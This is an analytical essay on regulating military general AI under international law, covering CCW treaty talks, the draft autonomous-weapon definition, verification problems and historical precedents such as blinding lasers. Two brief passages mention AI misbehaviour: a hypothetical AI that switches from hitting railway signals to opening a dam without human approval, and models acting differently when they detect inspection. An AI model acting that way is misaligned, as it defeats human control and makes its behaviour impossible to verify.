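States could settle many of these questions by treaty, including whether one state may poison another's models. No treaty talks on general AI in war are known to be under way. The closest are the talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems under the CCW, a 1980 framework convention whose protocols each restrict one type of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and five protocols, the newest from 2003.

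### What governments want

Russia thinks existing law is enough. At a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the CCW's review conference, its delegate argued that IHL applies fully to weapons that use AI and said Russia saw no convincing case for additional preventive bans or restrictions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, also records Russia's view that autonomous weapons have big humanitarian advantages. Russia accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how.

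Austria told the same meeting that states need a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". It fears that governments will otherwise develop so many different interpretations that IHL will suffer. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also want binding rules.

At the review conference in November, the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, Jurist reported. Türkiye wants the talks to produce only a framework that records where states agree, and opposes using them as a step towards a binding treaty. Britain and China were less definite in September. Britain asked for a mandate that could command broad support, and China supported developing rules within the CCW by consensus.

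Russia is right that there is no legal vacuum, since distinction and proportionality already apply to A's attack on the bridge. But its answer on human control leaves open the main question of what counts as control. If A gives its officers four minutes to review each strike and B gives its officers four seconds, both can claim that humans are in control. A treaty could settle this, but only if it were more specific than existing law.

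Much of the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (GGE), repeats existing law. It prohibits attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons and the use of any such weapon that cannot comply with IHL, both of which are already illegal. It is more useful where it turns general duties into practical measures. Under the draft, for example, states should limit which types of targets a system may attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times. They should also prevent the system from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, and be able to switch it off in time.

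These measures could have mattered when A's general AI gave up on B's railway signals and opened a dam, because a rule against changing the mission would have required A to block that change in advance. However, the draft mostly uses "should" for such measures, and the experts replaced it with a final version in September 2026. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also called the final report incomplete, but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

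### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. They had two main proposals for a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

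On 29 October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument". Five states voted against it (the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel) and nine abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). However, the resolution did not require the instrument to be binding, and the committee votes before the full Assembly does.

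Fewer states have committed themselves to a binding treaty. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker claim. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts states that accept the experts' text as a basis for negotiations. A state could be one of the 163 without belonging to either of these groups, so 163 is a poor estimate of how many would sign a treaty.

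The conference overran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November before deciding that the expert group should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The parties will not decide whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the group has finished drafting. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the decision a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

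Løvold (2026), whose newsletter favours a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that both countries weakened the text during the week, but that Russia alone finally refused the word "negotiate". Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

A mandate to "elaborate" a text can produce a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty in 2024. However, that resolution specified a convention from the start, while the CCW decision specifies only an instrument. The new CCW mandate still goes further than the previous one, which asked the experts only for "a set of elements of an instrument".

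### How consensus weakened the text

The CCW decides by consensus, so in practice any state can block a decision. Løvold describes how the mandate shrank as a result. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the key parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday the drafters tried a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

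At about two on Saturday morning, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

Governments that wanted a treaty made most of the concessions because they had more to lose if the talks failed. Governments satisfied with existing law can accept a failed conference, so those that want a treaty have reason to accept a weaker text each time someone threatens to block the current one. The same incentives will apply in 2028. The group must also agree the instrument by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a binding protocol after two years of drafting.

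The 163 states could avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere, as many governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules will now have to do this. Russia considers other forums counterproductive. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. If B signed a strict treaty and A stayed out, B would have to keep its general AI within limits that A could ignore.

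The absence of the United States and China would weaken a treaty on general AI more than one on landmines, which dozens of countries could make. Companies in those two countries build the leading AI models, so a treaty that neither country joined would leave out the most capable systems. It could still have indirect effects. An American company that wanted to sell to armies in fifty treaty states might build the required controls into its product, and American forces fighting alongside those armies might have to accept some of the same limits.

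### Would the draft definition cover general AI?

Under the experts' September report, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines at least one weapon with technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

Before the group adopted the report, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record his understanding that this wording defines a system by its capability, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The group had considered definitions based on a system's purpose or main function but did not adopt them. A definition based on capability can more easily include general AI, which has no fixed purpose, though whether it covers a particular system depends on the job that system does.

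**A drone that selects targets.** Suppose A releases a drone over the road to destroy any ammunition truck it finds. The definition covers this drone because A's officers have chosen only a class of targets, and the drone decides which trucks to hit. The chair distinguished a class of targets from a specific group that the officers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If an officer picked out nine trucks and sent the drone to destroy them, A could argue that the drone was not an autonomous weapon on that mission. The definition applies in the same way whether a general AI or a much simpler program flies the drone.

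A has ordered its general AI to plan a campaign that stops ammunition reaching the front by Friday. If the AI can launch the drones itself, it is probably part of an autonomous weapon system. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari illustrates that test with a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery. The station is not part of the weapon because the battery can fire without the data. A could have made the same argument about its AI, since the drones can fly without it. The new phrase, "operating together", seems to cover looser arrangements, but the chair said that the meaning had not changed, so governments may still disagree about whether it does.

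The planner is harder to classify if an officer must approve each strike. That approval may depend on a software setting that A can switch off in seconds. Under a literal reading of the definition, the combined system is then already capable of killing without a human, even if A never uses it that way. Many governments would probably resist this reading, because it could make almost any armed drone connected to a planning model count as an autonomous weapon. But if the officer's approval is enough to take the system outside the definition, A could avoid the instrument by having someone press "confirm" every ten seconds.

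Sari points out that the focus on capability could also mean that non-weapon sensors and software need a legal review merely because they could feed information to an autonomous weapon. For a general model, the requirement could extend to any copy that A's army can connect to its drones.

If the AI only writes a plan that A's staff carry out with crewed aircraft, the definition does not cover it, even if the staff follow the plan exactly. The instrument would therefore regulate a drone that selects which of two trucks to attack, but not a model whose advice persuades a general to besiege a city.

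**A model that advises on going to war.** Two years before the war, A's ministers might ask a general AI whether to bomb B's data centre. The definition does not cover this use, because the model operates no weapon and the ministers make the decision. A broader definition would not solve this within the CCW, which regulates how states fight, not whether they may start fighting. The experts' rules on targets, areas and deactivation also do not obviously apply to advice given to ministers. The instrument might apply if A let the AI order A's drones to retaliate automatically, but it would regulate only the attack. The UN Charter would still govern whether going to war was lawful.

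Governments have dealt with a small part of this problem outside treaties. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the CCW text, their statement addresses the decision directly, but it covers only nuclear weapons and is not legally binding.

The experts' definition is also provisional, so states could add planning systems to it in 2027 or 2028. But Russia and the United States have resisted rules for drones that pick their own targets, and would be unlikely to accept rules for the software their general staffs use.

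### How could one state check another's AI?

Missiles are large objects that states have to build, move and store. Satellites can photograph their launchers, and inspectors can count the missiles. Under New START, an arms control treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, each country's inspectors could visit the other's bases and check how many warheads a selected missile carried. A country that destroys a missile in front of witnesses needs time and a factory to replace it.

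Suppose states A and B agree that no general AI may launch an attack without human approval. B's inspector visits A's headquarters and sees that no drone fires until an officer approves. An hour after the inspector leaves, A can remove that step with a software update. A can also keep a second copy of the model at another site, so deleting one copy in front of the inspector would not prove that the model is gone.

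A general AI's civilian uses make inspection harder. A missile in a warehouse is evidence of a missile programme, but a general AI in a data centre may be used for a hospital's accounts. The inspector would have to examine the model's instructions, connections and users to find out whether it is also used to plan attacks. A company might refuse this access because it could expose trade secrets and customers' data.

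A would have a military reason to refuse as well. If B's inspector could test the model thoroughly, B might learn which false signals make A's drones hold fire. An inspector who counts the warheads on a missile, by contrast, does not learn how to stop it. The model might also behave differently if it detected the inspection, as models sometimes do in safety tests.

Some checks are still possible. An inspector could take a digital fingerprint of an approved model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and later confirm that a drone runs the same version. This would not reveal hidden copies or changes to the instructions that A gives the model. Inspectors could also monitor the largest data centres, because training an advanced model takes so many processors that it is hard to hide. Running a finished model takes far fewer, so this method suits a limit on training better than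 a limit on how armies use AI.

The experts' 2025 draft avoids the problem by not providing for inspections. States would investigate incidents through their own internal procedures and exchange information about weapons reviews voluntarily. Türkiye said in September that the final report should not require anyone to share source code or training data.

A treaty could still be useful without inspections. IHL has always depended largely on training, discipline and prosecutions, not on monitoring every attack for proportionality. A ban on attacks without human approval could work similarly, by changing what A teaches its officers and what its companies build. Inspections matter more for an agreement that A would keep only if it were sure that B was keeping it too. A promise not to develop a decisive military AI would be such an agreement, because a single hidden violation could give B a large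 advantage.

### Rules without a treaty

Only states make IHL, through treaties and custom. Experts, courts and the ICRC influence how states understand the rules but cannot impose new ones. Governments and experts can prepare for general AI in several other ways, which differ in what they can bind.

| Instrument | Who makes it | What it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | The CCW's parties, by consensus | States that accept the protocol |
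| General Assembly resolution | A majority of UN members | No state, although the vote can be evidence of custom |
| Political declaration | The governments that endorse it | No state legally, although breaking it may have a political cost |
| Expert manual | Lawyers, usually acting in a personal capacity | Nobody, although courts and governments may rely on it |
| Military manual | A defence ministry | That country's forces, if it has the status of an order |
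| National position | A government | Usually nobody, but a clear public promise can bind the state that makes it |

Political declarations are the quickest to agree on because governments risk little by joining. In 2023 the United States launched one on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than fifty states have endorsed. It covers military AI in general, not only weapons, so it can apply to the campaign planner that the CCW definition may miss. But it is not legally binding, and Russia and China have not endorsed it.

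Expert manuals can be much more detailed. The best-known example is the *Tallinn Manual*, in which a group of lawyers set out how international law applies to cyber operations. Lawyers have been drafting a Lieber Manual since January 2025, and the work is expected to continue into 2027. Unlike diplomats, the drafters of such a manual do not need Russia's agreement on the text. Where they disagree, they can record majority and minority views, for instance on whether a commander may adopt an AI's judgement of what is excessive.

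That freedom is also a weakness, since a government can reject the result. The second *Tallinn Manual*, published in 2017, treated sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break, and Britain rejected that view the following year. A manual on AI would be most useful to a state with few military lawyers and would have less influence on the Pentagon, which has thousands.

A more modest tool is the field manual by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, it describes realistic situations in which armies might use autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, with questions to guide a state's legal analysis. States answer the questions themselves, which may be why UNIDIR could run workshops on the scenarios in the same week that the delegates were arguing over the final report.

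Military manuals have the most direct effect on soldiers. If A's manual forbids officers to approve a strike without reading the AI's casualty estimate, an officer who ignores the rule can face discipline the next day, and A does not need to negotiate with B first. But A's defence minister can delete the rule as easily as it was written.

A government can make its own commitment harder to reverse. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly promising to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, even though no other state had promised anything in return. A government could similarly declare that it will never let an AI decide to start a war. The promise would have to be clear and show an intention to be bound, so a minister's remark that humans will stay "in the loop" would not be enough.

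National positions can also help change the law for everyone, but states can prevent this. When Türkiye accepted the experts' report, it stated that the word "must" in the text reflected only each state's existing obligations, and that its acceptance did not turn those passages into customary law. Statements like this help states agree on a text, but also make the text harder to use against any of them later. If A published an equally careful position on general AI, B's lawyers would learn what A thinks the law requires, but might find little in it to enforce.

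## How have laws written before a weapon fared?

Early regulation is legal control of a weapon before it exists or before armies have used it widely in battle. Sarah Percy of the University of Queensland and Neil Renic compare three attempts at it in *A matter of time* (*International Affairs*, 2025). States restricted explosive bullets in 1868, but that rule has partly eroded. They banned bombing from balloons in 1899, and the ban lapsed. Their 1995 ban on blinding lasers has held so far.

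### Explosive bullets

In 1863 Russian engineers developed a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, which made it useful against ammunition wagons. By 1867 they had a version that also exploded in soft material such as the human body. Tsar Alexander II then invited other governments to St Petersburg to discuss giving up such bullets. The weapon was new but already existed, and the delegates thought it caused more suffering than necessary to put a soldier out of the fight.

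In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, the signatory states renounced explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The promise covered only wars among themselves. Britain had wanted this limit, which left it free to use the bullets in colonial wars. Russia's motives may not have been purely humane either. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015), a study of why states accept limits on some weapons and reject them on others, reports speculation that Russia feared an arms race it could not afford.

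By the late 1890s Britain was making a new bullet at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, that expanded on impact instead of exploding and left much larger wounds than the standard rifle bullet. When critics in Parliament complained in 1898, the government correctly replied that the Declaration covered only explosive bullets, but it had more trouble denying that the new bullet broke the spirit of the rule.

The Hague Peace Conference banned expanding bullets in 1899, over British and American objections. The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, argued that ordinary bullets would not stop a "savage" in a colonial war. Some other governments supported the ban partly because they expected it to hurt Britain most. Britain joined in 1907. The United States never has, although it has indicated that it would follow the rule in wars between states.

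Percy and Renic consider the original ban on explosive bullets mostly unchallenged, but Watts calls it "widely regarded as obsolete". The 400-gram limit has clearly weakened, since states later fielded exploding rounds well below that weight for use against lightly armoured vehicles, arguing that the Declaration did not cover weapons aimed at equipment. The ICRC holds that customary law still forbids using exploding bullets against people. The United States accepts only a narrower ban, on bullets designed to explode inside the body.

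The reasoning of the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration has lasted better than its weight limit for explosive projectiles. According to the ICRC's text, the delegates wanted to fix the point at which "the necessities of war ought to yield to the requirements of humanity". Their objection to useless suffering became a general principle of IHL, and lawyers now apply it in every weapons review, including reviews of weapons that nobody in 1868 could have foreseen.

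### Bombing from the air

The delegates at The Hague in 1899 knew little about air power. Armies had used balloons on a small scale, and people were speculating about future aircraft. A bomb dropped from a drifting balloon could land almost anywhere, but some delegates expected steerable airships to be more accurate before long, so the conference banned bombing from the air for only five years. In the ICRC's text of the declaration, the ban also covers "other new methods of a similar nature", which was broad enough to include aeroplanes four years before the Wright brothers flew one.

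The ban expired on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. A second Hague conference agreed to renew it in 1907, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia, which had joined the first ban, did not ratify the renewal. France and Germany had made progress in aeronautics and expected to benefit from it. Britain had refused the first ban but supported the renewal because it now feared aircraft would threaten its navy. The 1907 conference also forbade bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", which covered attacks from the air.

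Italy was the first country to drop bombs from an aeroplane, in Libya in 1911. In the First World War, Germany made 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study of when limits on weapons succeed. The raids killed about 1,400 people.

Lawyers appointed by several governments drafted the 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare. The rules prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military targets. Aircrews could not attack a target if doing so meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. Close to the front line, however, they could bomb a town if there was reason to think it held enough troops to justify the danger to civilians. No government ever adopted the rules. A few years later the United States proposed abolishing bombers, but other states rejected the idea, partly because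 countries could turn airliners into bombers.

When war broke out in September 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed, but Germany promptly bombed Poland, arguing that the 1907 rule protected only undefended towns and that Warsaw had defences. Germany and Britain were more careful with each other at first. Then, on 24 August 1940, German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Germany began the Blitz, and both sides were soon attacking cities deliberately. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the earlier restraint to fear of retaliation and give the law little credit.

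States did not agree on detailed, binding rules for air attacks on land targets until Additional Protocol I in 1977. The Protocol forbids attackers to treat several separate military targets in a city as a single target, as much wartime bombing had in effect done. It regulates what attackers may hit and how much care they must take, but not which aircraft states may own. The 1923 rules had taken much the same approach. Bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the 54 years between the two texts.

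### Blinding lasers

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers at the talks that produced the CCW in 1980, when armies were already using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. Other states rejected the proposal. They disagreed about whether blinding caused unnecessary suffering, and they worried that a ban would cover useful lasers as well as harmful ones. Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986 with the ICRC's support, but many governments thought such weapons were science fiction.

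Campaigners against blinding lasers had no victims to show, so they compared the lasers with gas, a weapon people already hated. The title of a 1994 ICRC pamphlet, *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?*, referred to soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two types of laser that could blind people, which made the threat much harder to dismiss. The Pentagon dropped its opposition and cancelled its research programme.

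States adopted the ban on blinding lasers in October 1995 as a protocol to the CCW. It forbids them to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. They may still use lasers to aim, damage sensors and dazzle people temporarily. The protocol had 110 parties in July 2024, according to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, and Scharre and Lamberth consider the ban remarkably successful.

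The ban on blinding lasers succeeded, but armies may have given up little by accepting it. Watts points out that a blinding laser, like a rifle, needs a clear line of sight, and that it reaches few targets a rifle cannot.

The protocol also has the odd result that a soldier may lawfully burn an enemy to death with a laser but may not blind the same person. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post on Just Security, criticises this result and argues that such bans preserve a "snapshot in time" of technology and public feeling, and may rule out a later weapon that would have saved lives. This is a fair warning about broad bans, but it applies less to the laser protocol, whose narrow wording leaves dazzling available as the milder option.

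Renic drew a lesson about timing from this case in a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous Weapons Systems: When is the right time to regulate?* In Renic's view, states are most likely to accept an early ban when a usable weapon seems imminent but armies have not yet fought with it. Before then the danger seems unreal, and afterwards some armies depend on the weapon.

### Can a failed rule still be useful?

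Percy and Renic would judge an early rule both by whether it restrains the weapon and by what later lawmakers build from it. By the second measure, even the 1923 draft air rules did some good, although they never entered into force. The League of Nations relied on them when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law when it considered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

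An early rule can also help extend the law to similar weapons. Once states had condemned bullets that exploded in the body, Britain found it hard to explain why bullets that expanded there were acceptable. Percy and Renic add that weapons rarely become unregulated once states have agreed rules for them. They think the campaign to ban autonomous weapons before they were used in battle has failed, but they expect its work on definitions and human control to help if governments later become more willing to act.

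States banned gas projectiles in 1899, used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, and banned its use again in 1925. Many attached reservations to the 1925 ban that let them retaliate in kind. A Hoover Institution essay describes how the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention went further, banning the production and possession of chemical weapons and creating an organisation to carry out inspections. By 2022 that organisation had verified the destruction of 99% of declared stockpiles.

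Early wording can also give states an excuse. The 1899 ban covered projectiles that spread gas but did not mention canisters, so Germany could claim to have respected the text when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. It excused its bombing of Warsaw in the same way. Percy and Renic accept that early rules are often too narrow or too broad, but expect later law to correct them. That took 31 years for expanding bullets, 26 for gas canisters and 78 for bombing.

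States can also withdraw from treaties that regulate weapons. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, describes "unprecedented" withdrawals in 2025 from the treaties on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. These withdrawals weaken the general claim that regulation is hard to undo, although most members have stayed. They are not a direct test of early regulation, because both treaties came long after armies had used these weapons widely.

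### Watts's criteria applied to general AI

Watts gives more weight to a weapon's characteristics than to when the rule was written. After surveying weapons from poison to nuclear bombs, Watts identifies six features that help predict whether states will accept limits: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. Watts does not discuss general AI, but these features can be used to assess the system that plans A's attack on the bridge.

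Effectiveness matters most, because states resist limits on effective weapons. Watts divides effectiveness into access, the ability to reach enemy weaknesses that other weapons cannot, and dominance, the power to win battles or wars. General AI could provide a lot of access, for instance by finding a way into B's railway signals that no human hacker had noticed. Its power to win wars is much more doubtful, but governments act on what they expect. Scharre and Lamberth think armies turned to gas in 1915 partly because they did not yet know how little it would achieve. Similarly, A could want to try general AI before giving it up because A does not know what the technology can do.

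The evidence on novelty is mixed. States accepted early limits on aerial bombing and chemical weapons but resisted them on submarines and nuclear weapons. Armed forces tend to welcome a new weapon that resembles something they already have and to distrust one that doesn't. A's generals will probably welcome general AI if they see it as a faster planning staff, but they may instead see it as a threat to their own jobs.

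The best argument for acting early is that states give up a weapon more easily before they have bought it, trained with it and planned around it. But armies already use general-purpose language models, and a general AI may reach them as the next version of software they depend on. If so, much of the resistance to legal limits that normally follows deployment could form before general AI exists.

Medical compatibility concerns the wounds a weapon causes. States have been readier to restrict weapons whose injuries resist ordinary medical treatment, such as those that leave fragments X-rays cannot detect or burn the retina beyond repair. General AI does not cause a distinctive kind of wound. If A's system sends a drone to hit a truck, the driver's injuries are the same as if an officer had sent it. Campaigners therefore cannot rely on the argument about unnecessary suffering that worked against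 bullets and lasers.

Watts finds that disruptive weapons nearly always reach the battlefield, even when the powerful want to stop them. Medieval rulers could not keep the crossbow out of war, and Britain failed to get rid of the submarine. General AI might upset the balance between states much more than either did. Percy and Renic's cases suggest a partial exception, because Britain came to support the balloon ban out of fear of disruption. States that expect to lose the race for general AI might likewise support limits on it. But the balloon ban failed despite Britain's support, because the states that expected to gain from aircraft did not join it.

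Notoriety is the hardest feature to predict. Landmines were useful and widely deployed, but campaigners persuaded most states to renounce them. They might do the same for particular uses of general AI, such as choosing people to kill. Stigmatising the whole technology would be harder if voters used the same model to do their taxes. It is also harder to build stigma when people disagree about AI's role, as they still do about the strike on the school in Minab.

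Effectiveness, medical compatibility and disruptiveness thus point towards resistance, and only deployment clearly favours early rules. This suggests poor prospects for a ban on military general AI, but the forecast is rough. Watts gives the six criteria no fixed weights, which makes it much easier to explain an outcome afterwards than to predict one. Watts also concedes that politics, timing and even personalities can matter more. Poison, for example, is highly disruptive, yet societies have banned it since ancient times.

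Watts also observes that a weapon may resist a ban but tolerate limits on its use. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, for example, forbids dropping them from aircraft on military targets among concentrations of civilians, but lets soldiers use them against enemy troops elsewhere. Scharre and Lamberth's evidence suggests caution about setting detailed limits of this kind on how armies use general AI, because complicated limits on bombing and submarines collapsed in wartime, while complete bans on gas and blinding lasers held up much better. A ban on gas is easy to understand and leaves little to argue about, but bomber crews in 1940 could not obey a rule to bomb a railway station and spare the houses next to it, even when they tried.

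These findings are compatible if detailed limits are easier to agree on but harder to keep. A complete ban on one narrow use might avoid both problems. For example, states could forbid any AI to order a nuclear launch, and they would not have to define which other uses of AI in war are acceptable.

### How much three cases can show

Percy and Renic chose three cases from what they describe as a small number of early attempts. According to a University of Oxford seminar notice, their wider project covered six cases and three kinds of timing: before a weapon's use in battle, during its early use, and after long and widespread use. The article covers only early rules, so it cannot show that they do better than late ones. States banned landmines and cluster munitions after decades of use, which suggests a late rule can also work. All three cases also produced some kind of agreement, and a proposal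 that failed and left no trace would be less likely to attract a historian's attention.

The theory is also hard to disprove if a rule can fail for 78 years and still count as a useful template. The reuse of the 1923 draft is evidence that early work can help later lawyers, but it does not show that states would have written a weaker Protocol in 1977 without that draft. They had also seen what bombing did to Warsaw, London and Hiroshima, and may have learned more from that than from any document.

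A more basic difference between general AI and most of these weapons is the breadth of its uses. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine, which changed almost everything armies did. A promise to keep AI out of war would resemble a promise by nineteenth-century states to fight without industry. They do not conclude that regulation is hopeless, since states did regulate particular products of industry, including gas shells and submarines. Those rules failed for reasons other than unclear definitions, whereas the definition of AI is itself open to dispute.

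Aviation is therefore a better guide to regulating AI than bullets are. Aircraft had enormous civilian value and improved quickly, and the attempt to abolish bombers had to contend with airliners that could be converted into bombers. The rules that lasted concern what an attacker may do from the air. They did not depend on predicting how aircraft would develop, so they apply equally well to jets and drones. A rule about decisions, such as who must judge whether an attack is excessive, might survive changes in AI for the same reason.

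The laser protocol is harder to copy for general AI. Scharre and Lamberth think early rules work best when they concern what a weapon is meant to do, because drafters cannot predict its technical details. Unlike a laser designed to blind, a general AI has no fixed purpose, so drafters would have to base the rule on the task an army gives it.

Violations of even a simple rule about tasks would be harder to detect than violations of the ban on gas, which would make the rule harder to enforce. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states keep such promises in wartime mainly because they fear retaliation in kind. For that to work, each side has to notice when the other cheats. Soldiers in a trench know when they have been gassed, but B's soldiers could not tell whether a person or a general AI had chosen the bridge as a target.

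## Is it worth doing the legal work before general AI exists?

Anticipatory legal work is any legal preparation for a technology before it arrives, such as a scholarly article, an official interpretation or a treaty. For general AI, lawyers and diplomats would spend time now on rules that might not matter for years, or might not fit the technology when it arrives. Whether the work is worth doing early depends on how long it takes, when general AI arrives, and how much it relies on guesses about what general AI will be like.

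### Arguments for starting early

Armies try to predict new threats and prepare for them, and Jensen (2014), a former chief of international law in the US Army, thinks their lawyers can do the same. Many lawyers assume that the law of war can only change after new weapons appear. *The Future of the Law of Armed Conflict* quotes one scholar's view that it "always lags at least a generation behind". Jensen accepts that this has usually been true but denies that it has to be.

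States could instead wait to see what a weapon does and then write rules for it quickly, which would leave them free to experiment in the meantime. Jensen, in *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling*, replies that even a quick reaction comes too late for the people designing the weapon, who need to know from the law what they may build. Article 36 requires a state to check a weapon while still developing it, and a later article of the same Protocol requires legal advisers for the commanders who use it. If the law is unclear, each adviser has to guess, and one state's adviser may approve what another's would forbid. Jensen adds that the law has given states this kind of guidance on balloons, submarines, aircraft and nuclear weapons.

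An early signal would help with the general AI that plans A's attack on the bridge. If A's lawyers announce in 2027 that a person must decide how many civilian deaths are excessive, engineers can make the system stop and ask a person for that decision. If the lawyers wait until A has bought the system and retired half its planning staff, they will be under pressure to conclude that clicking "confirm" is enough. However, the companies that train the leading models would probably notice the signal only when a defence ministry put it into a contract.

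Jensen, who helped write the *Tallinn Manual* on cyber operations, uses it as the main example. The experts spent three years on it. Most of them found that the traditional definition of an "attack" did not settle which cyber operations the law covers, and concluded that stopping a computer system from functioning might also count as one. The example shows that applying old law to a new technology can take a lot of work. It is weaker evidence for doing that work in advance, because states were already carrying out cyber operations when the experts began.

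Garcia (2016), in *Future arms, technologies, and international law*, proposes "preventive security governance", in which states would derive specific norms from existing international law where rules are missing or imprecise, so that each knows what to expect from the others. Garcia concedes that "history works against preventive norm making", because campaigns for treaties need evidence of harm and an unused weapon has not harmed anyone. Garcia also quotes a 2015 open letter in which AI researchers warned that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". The researchers were right, since armies have used such weapons, but states still have no treaty on them.

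Agreement should also be easier before armies depend on a weapon, although they already use language models, which weakens that argument. If rival states don't know which of them will get general AI first, each also has some reason to want a rule that protects the weaker side. But the United States and China know they lead the field, so they have less reason to want such a rule. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre 2023) accordingly treats military AI as difficult to control, but sets out steps states could take now to make later agreements more likely to succeed.

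*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law obliges states to address potentially severe risks to human health from AI, and to cooperate in doing so, even without conclusive evidence of how likely those risks are. It bases this on the precautionary principle, which it treats as part of international law, but governments disagree about the principle's legal status. Even if the argument is right, it does not establish which precautions states must take, since publishing an interpretation of existing law and banning a technology could both count.

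### Arguments for waiting

Jensen admits that prediction is "fraught with the potential for serious error". The 2014 article opens with a scenario set in 2016, in which a virus gives most people flu but kills the US president, whose DNA it targets. Jensen thought such events seemed inevitable, but none has come to light. The later article lists robotics, cyber tools and nanotechnology as technologies that states were trying to turn into weapons. Of these, only robots and cyber operations are now ordinary parts of war. A lawyer in 2014 could hardly have known which of the three to leave until later.

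The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) argues that anticipating developments is useful only up to three or four years ahead. It criticises the draft report for suggesting that governments missed a chance to secure the internet around 1975. The internet protocol did not exist until six years later, so regulators would have had to write security rules for a network that nobody had yet designed.

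An expected technology may also never arrive, or arrive decades late. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists many technologies that people at the time thought inevitable but governments delayed or abandoned. Governments abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft because of cost and safety concerns, and gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think".

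Maas uses these cases to argue that restraint is possible, but they are also a warning about drafting rules for a technology that seems imminent. Lawyers who spent the 1980s on a treaty about thinking machines would have waited decades to use it, and they would probably have written it for programs that follow hand-coded logical rules, not for language models. The evidence that general AI is coming is much stronger now, but it does not show what form general AI will take.

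Even a sensible rule can go out of date quickly. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how governments should prepare for AI that transforms society, discusses a 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the governor had not vetoed the bill, California would have needed another law to change the threshold, and changing one in a treaty would be harder still.

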